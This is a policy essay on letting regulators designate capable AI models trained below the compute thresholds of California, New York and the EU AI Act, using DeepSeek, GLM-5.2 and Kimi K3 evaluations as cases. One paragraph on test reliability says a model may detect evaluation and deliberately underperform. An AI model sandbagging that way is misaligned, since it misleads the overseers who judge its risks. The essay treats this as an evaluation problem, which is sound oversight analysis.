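# Agency Designation of AI Models Below the Compute Threshold for Frontier Reporting

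## Why a compute trigger misses some capable models

Frontier AI laws put special duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. American legislators mostly identify those models by the amount of computation used in training, and usually set the threshold at 10^26 operations. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted that figure, and a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives repeats it. If a model trained with fewer operations performs like those above the threshold, should its developer owe the same reports, and who should decide? One option is to let the agency that runs the law designate the model, which means naming it individually to bring it under the duties. Whether an agency needs this power depends a good deal on how a model can become capable with little compute.

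### What the laws count

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which adds or multiplies two numbers with decimal points. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has traveled, with a chip's operations per second as the car's speed. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at around $100 million.

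Legislators care about total training compute because it roughly predicts how capable a model will be. As developers add compute and data, a model's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve, and its practical abilities also improve, though less smoothly. Developers have to plan their chip use before a large run, so they know in advance whether they will cross the threshold. The count leaves little room for dispute, although the industry has no agreed standard for it yet, and outsiders can check it easily because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Capability tests do worse on each of these points because they come only after training, different evaluators choose different tests, and a developer could deliberately train a model to score low. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, places the choice of compute in the same history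 as the kilogram, which helped officials make sense of messy local trade.

The Biden administration set the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it, and did not derive it from a measurement of danger. Cohere (2024), an AI developer, noted that no deployed model had yet reached the threshold and interpreted the choice as a belief about what future levels of compute would bring. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, sees "no strong technical basis" for the definitions now in statute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report for the state, is less critical and treats any threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

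Covered developers are mostly required to disclose information. California's SB 53, whose language New York has since adopted, is a typical example. Every developer over the compute threshold must publish a transparency report, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law doesn't require developers to get permission before building or releasing a model, but it protects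 whistleblowers and lets the state's Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation.

### Four ways to be capable on less compute

The most general cause is that developers get better at training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one capability scale. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

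$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here k is how much capability increases with compute, and b is everything else, namely the quality of the algorithms and the data. The estimate of k, about 0.168, comes from comparing small and large models within three families of Meta's Llama, since models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly 6. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes under 2 × 10^25 a year later and about 3 × 10^24 the year after that.

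The figure of 6 is uncertain, mostly because of k, and across the three Llama families the estimate runs from 1 (no saving) to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group where Ho works, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and credits much of the gain to better data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points to a lower rate, and its experiments suggest that the savings shrink in small training runs. Epoch AI converts its results to 2.23 times a year at 10^23 FLOP, but warns that this is an extrapolation from experiments that stopped at 10^18. If savings do shrink in small runs, a developer just under the threshold gains more from new methods than one far below it.

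At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates progress of 16 to 60 times a year over 2023–2025. It takes a capability level and tracks the model that has reached it with the least compute so far. This is arguably the right measure for sub-threshold models, because what matters is how little compute a later developer needs to match a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP. The measure is noisy, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200 times for the coming year. But even the low estimates are a problem for a fixed threshold. At 2.23 times a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 2 × 10^25 after two years. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are the most commonly cited example.

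Distillation is another way to make a capable model with less compute. A developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, and the student acquires some of the teacher's capabilities. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and they also complain that others distill their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, though Anthropic is a competitor of those laboratories.

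How much training compute distillation saves depends on what the student model has to learn. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a saving of up to about 10 times, which would let a student trained with 10^25 operations match a model trained with 10^26. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained on worked answers from commercial models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. On MATH, a harder set, it reached only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% after training on questions and answers without the working. The student therefore learned the easier skill but little of the harder one, at least at that size and with that much data.

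California's SB 53 counts compute in a way that handles distillation badly. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) divides the compute used in distillation into the teacher's generation of text and the student's own training, which takes relatively little. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. That wording does not clearly include compute used by another company's teacher model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues more broadly that distillation and synthetic data often go uncounted. The gap is narrower when one company owns both models. SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, so a company with a large unreleased teacher is already a covered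 developer, even if the student it sells does not meet the definition of a frontier model.

A developer can also use more compute when the model answers, by having it reason at length before replying or by sampling hundreds of replies and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual on each answer can replace about 100 times the training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26. Returns usually flatten after that, but in mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. The experiments behind these estimates date from before 2025 and, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, were not designed to measure this tradeoff.

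They also doubt that many developers would find it worth the money, since every answer costs more. That is a good reason to expect few such products with millions of users, but it is less reassuring about someone who wants only a handful of very good answers. The industry has also moved toward using more compute per answer. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and late 2025, when they were writing, was a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names reinforcement learning and answer-time compute as the two factors that have grown in importance relative to pre-training, the long first stage of training on bulk text. California counts reinforcement learning, but Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), which compared the European, British and revoked federal regimes,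 found that none of them addresses answer-time compute.

These savings overlap. Some of the gains that researchers attribute to better algorithms and data may well come from distillation, so multiplying the factors together would overstate their combined effect.

A specialised model that works only on proteins or molecules may need very little compute to be dangerous in its own field. The 2023 executive order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general figure. That number was a policy choice, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* raises the possibility that such models need too little compute for any threshold to be practical. Its example is MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers modified to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it produced tens of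 thousands of candidates, including known chemical warfare agents and new compounds with equal or higher predicted toxicity.

Lowering the compute threshold would not bring a tool like MegaSyn under SB 53, because the definition in Orrick's summary also requires a broad training set and generality of output, and MegaSyn has neither. Comparing such a model's overall capability with that of the covered models would also miss it, since it is better than they are at one thing but plainly does not match them overall.

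### Costly models that are nothing special

The trigger also errs by covering models that are less capable than some it misses. OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model to date, yet Ho and colleagues score it at 2.09, below OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini (2.16) and o3-mini (2.29). OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so outsiders can only estimate whether it exceeds 10^26. Benchmarks of general ability don't measure danger, but it would still be odd for a law to cover GPT-4.5 and not o3-mini.

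Models also stay covered as they age and fall behind the frontier. According to Maldonado, Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, became the first model to pass 10^26 in February 2025. Fifteen months later, Sexton (2026) listed Grok 4.3 as xAI's frontier model in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, but Grok 3 is still covered. Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, and by then many of them will be as ordinary as Grok 3 is now.

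### Statute, rulemaking or order

A government that wants to bring in a capable sub-threshold model can go about it in three ways.

- The legislature can amend the statute. Elected members decide, at the pace of a legislative session, and until they act the public carries the risk from the uncovered model while developers know exactly where they stand.
- The agency can change the number for everyone by rulemaking, that is, by issuing a general rule for a whole class, normally after public notice and comment. Officials decide within whatever limits the legislature set, they usually need months or longer, and the uncertainty falls on every developer near the line, including those whose models worry nobody.
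- The agency can designate the one model by order, which is a decision about a named party on the facts of its case. Officials decide here as well, perhaps within weeks if the law requires little in the way of a hearing, and the uncertainty falls on the developer of a capable sub-threshold model, who cannot tell from its own compute count whether the agency will name it.

California relies on amendments to update SB 53. Its Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year but may only recommend changes, the National Law Review notes. Amendments can also create gaps. New York's RAISE Act at first covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed them. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had a new Frontier Model Division set the compute threshold from January 2027, according to the California Assembly Privacy and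 Consumer Protection Committee. Congress could speed up a similar federal process by letting an agency issue the rule first and take comments afterwards. The European Commission can already designate models below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and Sexton observes that California and New York have no explicit equivalent.

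## DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a test case

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Both have open weights, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines. DeepSeek also published enough about V3 for outsiders to work out its training compute, and American officials later tested R1 and a successor to V3 themselves. An agency deciding whether to designate a sub-threshold model is unlikely to have more information than this.

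### How much compute V3 and R1 used

The usual estimate of the compute in a training run is

$$F = 6 \times N \times D$$

where D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model trains on and N is the number of parameters that work on each token. The 6 is the arithmetic per parameter per token. It takes one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and about twice that again to work backwards through the model and correct it.

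V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network, so only 37 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models. That gives

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

or a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Someone who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and still below 10^26.

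A second estimate of V3's training compute uses chip time. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, gives the training time as 2,788,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, at an estimated cost of $5.6 million. A comment in *artemium's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, puts the chip's peak speed at 1.4 × 10^15 operations per second and assumes that training used 40% of it. The product is 5.6 × 10^24 operations. The two estimates differ mostly because of the guess about utilization, and even chips running at peak speed throughout would have reached only 1.4 × 10^25. All the inputs come from DeepSeek, but it would have had to understate V3's compute about thirtyfold for the true figure to exceed the American threshold.

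Both estimates cover only the main training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that published figures usually leave out test runs and later fine-tuning, whereas the EU also counts the compute a developer uses to make synthetic data.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that V3 was R1's base model. DeepSeek then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its scores, so R1's total compute is higher than V3's. This extra training would have needed about twice V3's compute to take R1 past 10^25 operations, and about 29 times V3's compute to take it past 10^26. Passing 10^25 is unlikely and passing 10^26 is barely conceivable, since training V3 occupied 2,048 chips for 55 days and R1 came out only a month after V3.

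### What the models could do at release

At release, V3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 and matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *LLMs4All*, and R1 matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. These were leading models at the time, though all are now well behind the frontier. The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, all active, and Willison reports that Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. V3 therefore outperformed a model trained with 11 times as much compute.

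DeepSeek is weaker evidence against the 10^26 threshold than people often claim. Grok 3, the first model to exceed that threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, came out a month after R1, so an agency with the power to designate models "as capable as covered models" would probably have had nothing to compare R1 with. The case is better evidence against the EU's 10^25 threshold, which Llama 3.1 exceeded and V3 did not.

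The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, tested R1 later in 2025 and published R1's scores that December next to those of newer models. The newest American model in the comparison, GPT-5, came out about seven months after R1, so the score gaps overstate how far behind R1 was at release.

| Test (% correct) | R1 | R1-0528 (update) | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
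|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

R1 scored about two points below GPT-5 on general knowledge but solved less than a quarter as many Cybench tasks. Exam-style scores alone would have made R1 look close to the frontier, even though its Cybench result gave an official worried about hacking little reason to designate it. DeepSeek's update then roughly doubled R1's Cybench score, so a decision not to designate it on cyber grounds would have been out of date within months.

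### The open-weight models of 2026

The same calculation isn't possible for the leading open-weight models of 2026. There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for DeepSeek V4 Pro or for two models from Beijing companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, but the calculation requires the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. If K3 activated the same share of its parameters as V3 and trained on as many tokens, its training took about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. With a little over seven times as many tokens, it would have taken more than 10^26 FLOP.

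There is some reason to expect the lower end. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes Chinese and open-model companies as "compute-poor" and notes that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. But a company's total spending is weak evidence of how much compute it used for any single training run, and K3 may already be a covered model. This uncertainty is an argument for designation even if the threshold isn't too high, because an agency that can act on capability evidence doesn't have to prove how much compute a foreign company used.

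CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then combined the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Model i has a capability θ, task j has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

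$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI rescaled θ so that 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. V4 Pro is therefore far behind the frontier, but almost certainly ahead of Grok 3, a covered model. The number of models an agency could designate depends heavily on whether the statute compares them with the best or the worst covered model.

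Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually take ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. From these results, AISI estimates that open models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

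AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may just be bad at long plans. It also warns that the gap may not stay this small, since two closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026. Price is less reassuring for defenders, since a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, although V4 Pro didn't get as far.

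K3 showed the opposite pattern to GLM-5.2, with strong general ability but weaker hacking ability. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world for general intelligence in July 2026. The same month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind on hacking. On ExploitBench, where models try to build attacks on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In the network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack once in ten tries, so it can break into a small, badly defended network if someone gives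 it a way in.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the uneven profile, though this is speculation. More recent general scores also show the Chinese models slipping. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for the leading American model. It says tighter chip controls and defenses against distillation may widen the gap to nine months.

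### What evidence an agency could have, and when

The agency can run its own tests on an open-weight model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, without asking Z.ai for anything. CAISI has also become much faster at testing since R1.

| Model | Release | Government test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | CAISI, September 30, 2025 | about 8 months |
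| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | CAISI, December 12, 2025 | 5 weeks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI, May 1, 2026 | a month or less |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | CAISI, report dated July 8, 2026 | 3 weeks |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 23, 2026 | 1 week |

An eight-month delay is longer than the gap AISI measures between open and closed models, so a designation of R1 based on CAISI's tests would have come after the frontier had advanced. A delay of one to five weeks is short enough for the evidence to matter.

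The developer's own reports come sooner, usually on release day. DeepSeek's reports gave the parameters, tokens and chip hours used in the calculations above, along with benchmark scores. But developers choose what to report. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) records that Z.ai published coding results but none for cyber, agent security or safeguards, though an agency would be most interested in GLM-5.2's cyber skill.

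Outside evaluators such as Artificial Analysis can rank a new model within days. They mostly measure general ability, so their rankings are better for deciding which models to test than which to designate.

Incidents are the last evidence to arrive, and by then someone may already have been hurt. They can be informative even when the model does nothing wrong. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the safety restrictions on closed models prevented Hugging Face from using them to examine the malicious code. The Business Times (2026) reports in a Chinese-language article that the company's staff finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own servers. This is evidence of the model's cyber skill, though it came from defensive work.

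### Closed and unreleased models

All of this is much harder when the weights are private. K3 is a mild example, because AISI and CAISI tested it in the days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Moonshot's hosting limited them to some of their tests. Their overall cyber score for K3 is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the scores for the other models.

CAISI gets better access to American closed models. It tests versions with the system-level safeguards switched off, because otherwise refusals would hide what the model can do. These versions aren't public, so CAISI depends on the developer to supply them. A sub-threshold developer that expects to be designated if it scores well has a reason not to help. The agency could still pay for ordinary access, but the filters would interfere on the subjects it wants to test. It can't buy access to a model that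 the company uses only internally.

The agency may therefore need the reports to learn that it should require them. I think this problem is serious but limited, because a company selling a model has a strong incentive to advertise how good it is, and the largest American developers are already covered through their bigger models. The problem remains for a company that has never trained anything above 10^26 and either has a strong model it isn't selling or sells a specialized model whose customers don't publish benchmark scores. In those cases, a designation power does little unless the agency can also question companies it has not yet designated.

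### How far to trust the tests

Contamination is the best documented weakness of benchmarks. If a benchmark's questions or answers have leaked into the training data, a model can score well by remembering them. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The model did worse on tests that CAISI kept private or that DeepSeek had left out of its report. It scored 97% on a public set of competition mathematics problems, where Opus 4.6 scored 92%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

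Z.ai made a similar claim, placing GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test. Developers who advertise like this are in an awkward position if an agency wants to designate them, because their best defense is that their published scores overstate what their models can do.

Evaluators who don't find the right prompts, tools or settings will instead underestimate a model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a prompt format that Z.ai recommends, and AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. Small differences in setup may also explain why CAISI's two reports give GLM-5.2 different scores on ExploitBench, 21.4% and 24%. A designation that depended on a gap of two or three points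 would be hard to defend.

A model might also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, either because its developer trained it to or for reasons of its own. A low score alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability. Open weights help because the evaluator can retrain the model on similar tasks and see whether the score jumps, which usually isn't possible with only hosted access.

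Together, these errors mean that a high score on a private test, achieved with little elicitation effort, is a good reason to designate a model, while a low score is only a weak reason not to.

The test also has to measure the danger the law addresses. CAISI's overall score weights its five fields equally, so a model could become much better at hacking with only a small rise in its score. GLM-5.2 matched a model six months older overall but one four months older on cyber, and K3's general ranking was far better than its hacking performance. An agency could not have learned what it needed to know about cyberattacks from either model's general score.

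The published evidence on biology is thinner still. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models do, but that test measures the model's safeguards. It doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so it doesn't show how much the model could help someone make a weapon. AISI compares models with human experts in chemistry and biology, and it reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best models beat its expert baseline by up to 60% on some questions. An agency could run similar tests on a sub-threshold model.

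CAISI also faces a political difficulty. When it published its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates." The measurements may be sound, but a Chinese developer contesting a designation would quote him to argue that the evaluation was politically biased.

### Foreign developers whose weights are already public

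If an American agency had designated GLM-5.2 in July 2026, Z.ai could not have recalled the model. AISI explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards.

Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, too low to trigger SB 53's risk-framework duty, so under a similar law it would owe little more than a transparency report and notice of incidents. American officials would have difficulty collecting a fine from a company in Beijing if it had no American assets, and they couldn't easily check what it told them about its training or internal safety work.

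The agency would still have some leverage, because Chinese developers have a large American market. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, Chinese models handled 1.2% of the tokens used by American companies in December 2024 and 58% in July 2026, according to The Business Times. OpenRouter's customers are probably more price-conscious than most, so the share across the whole economy is likely lower. Chinese developers that want to keep their American customers might file a report to avoid looking untrustworthy. The designation would also warn those customers, although CAISI already publishes test results that can do the same without a reporting law.

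An agency learned most of what it wants to know about GLM-5.2's abilities without Z.ai's help. It couldn't learn from the weights what the developer plans to release next or which incidents the developer already knows about. Advance notice of releases would be the most useful. Moonshot offered K3 on its own servers on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, which left 11 days when a finding of serious danger might have changed its plans. A designation issued after the weights are out can only affect later models. Moonshot replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro within months, so an order that named only K3 would already be out of date.

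## The European Commission's power to designate models

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies directly in every member state, already allows the European Commission (the EU's executive) to designate a model trained below the compute threshold. The model's developer then has the same duties as developers of models above the threshold. The Commission's AI Office administers this part of the law. The Commission has not yet made a decision under this power, so legislators elsewhere can study only the law's wording.

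### Two routes to systemic-risk status

The Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model has this status if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by suitable tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Because capability is hard to judge, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

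Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the EU AI Act's articles, defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Read literally, this would cover a model that reached the frontier with 10^24 FLOP even if the Commission did nothing, and its provider (the Act's word for the developer) would have to report it. Nobody seems to expect providers to do this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the two routes the "compute threshold condition" and the "designation condition", and a company has little reason to report its own model when the Act names no benchmark or score. In practice, a model below the threshold is covered only if the Commission designates it.

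It is less clear how capable the model has to be. Article 51 requires equivalence to the most advanced models. Recital 111, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, instead describes models equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold". That is a much lower bar, because models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold still count as they age. DeepSeek-V3 would have met either test in December 2024, when it matched GPT-4o with about a third of the threshold compute. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI found to be about eight months behind the frontier in 2026, would meet only the lower one. A provider contesting a designation would point out that recitals help to interpret EU law but can't override its articles.

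The power is also limited to general-purpose models. The legal definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52* requires significant generality and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Commission therefore couldn't designate a drug-discovery tool like MegaSyn, and probably couldn't designate a strong model that a company keeps for its own research. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives a rough lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model, based on the Commission's 2025 guidelines. Designation thus matters mainly for models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes V3.

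### What a designated provider has to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must already draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. A provider whose model has systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. It must also evaluate the model, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The risks include nuclear, chemical or biological disasters, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, violations of their basic rights and models that escape human control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

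These duties go beyond reporting. The AI Act requires a company to reduce catastrophic risk, and the Commission can judge whether it has done enough, whereas California's SB 53 mostly requires a company to publish what it does about that risk. The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but providers don't need approval before release.

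Designation adds more duties for developers of open models than for other developers. Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but the exemption ends if the model has systemic risk. A company like DeepSeek would therefore have to meet the documentation duties it had been exempt from as well as the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

### From notification to designation

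Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may submit arguments that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk.

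If a provider doesn't notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* covers providers that failed to notify and models whose capabilities were unknown. This power is useful against a company that hides its compute. Article 52 also allows the Commission to designate a model that never met the compute presumption, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

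The right of rebuttal doesn't clearly extend to a provider whose model is below the compute threshold. Article 52 gives the right to a provider that meets the capability condition and submits arguments with its notification, and a company that the Commission designates below 10^25 will normally not have notified anything. This is partly logical, since no presumption applies to such a company and the Commission has to make the case itself. But on its face, Article 52 gives the company no chance to answer that case before its status is settled, which the developer of a 10^26 model would have.

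The scientific panel has up to 60 independent experts, at least 80% of them from the EU and its close neighbors (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). It can issue a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes on a full panel. It must contain the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

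An alert doesn't bind the Commission, which could designate the model without one. An alert mainly helps the Commission investigate. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the Commission may use its enforcement powers to assess the matter after an alert, once it has informed the board of member-state representatives. It can demand documents and run its own evaluation of the model. Before any alert, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if a third of the panel's members agree.

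This partly solves the problem that an agency may need a company's reports to learn that it should require them. CAISI depends on American developers to supply versions of closed models without safeguards, but the Commission can order access. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, it can demand model weights, source code and the same access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company can't watch what the evaluators try.

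Article 52 has a small drafting flaw. It refers to alerts about a concrete risk at EU level, under Article 90(1)(a), but not to alerts that a model meets the conditions for systemic-risk status, under Article 90(1)(b), though the second kind is the more obvious basis for a designation. A provider could argue that an alert under Article 90(1)(b) can't lead to a designation, but the argument would probably fail because the Commission can always designate a model on its own initiative.

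### The Annex XIII criteria

The Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when deciding whether to designate a model. Some are much more useful than others for assessing a model below the compute threshold.

| Criterion | What it means for a sub-threshold model |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Ambiguous for models like V3 that use only a small share of their parameters at a time |
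| (b) Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | Good data is one reason small runs can produce strong models, but outsiders can rarely judge it |
| (c) Training compute, or estimates from cost, time or energy | Counts against designation if the figure is known; helps if the provider won't disclose it |
| (d) Input and output modalities, such as text, images or biological sequences | Could count toward a general model with unusual skill in biology |
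| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | The main place for capability evidence |
| (f) Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Allows designation for popularity |
| (g) Number of registered end users | No figure attached |

Annex XIII does not weight its criteria or say how many a model must meet. Recital 111 calls for "an overall assessment", and the European Commission says in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. To designate an efficient model, the Commission would have to rely heavily on criterion (e), which covers test results, because the first three criteria mostly measure the resources used to build the model. If officials gave those three the same weight as test results, they would be least likely to designate the models that the compute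 trigger misses.

Because the Commission can choose how to weigh the criteria, a provider can't tell from the list whether the Commission would designate its model, though it can work out the model's compute before training starts. The provider would also find it hard to challenge a designation by arguing that the Commission gave the criteria the wrong weight. The Commission can reduce the uncertainty because Article 52 empowers it to specify and update the criteria through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council of the EU can block.

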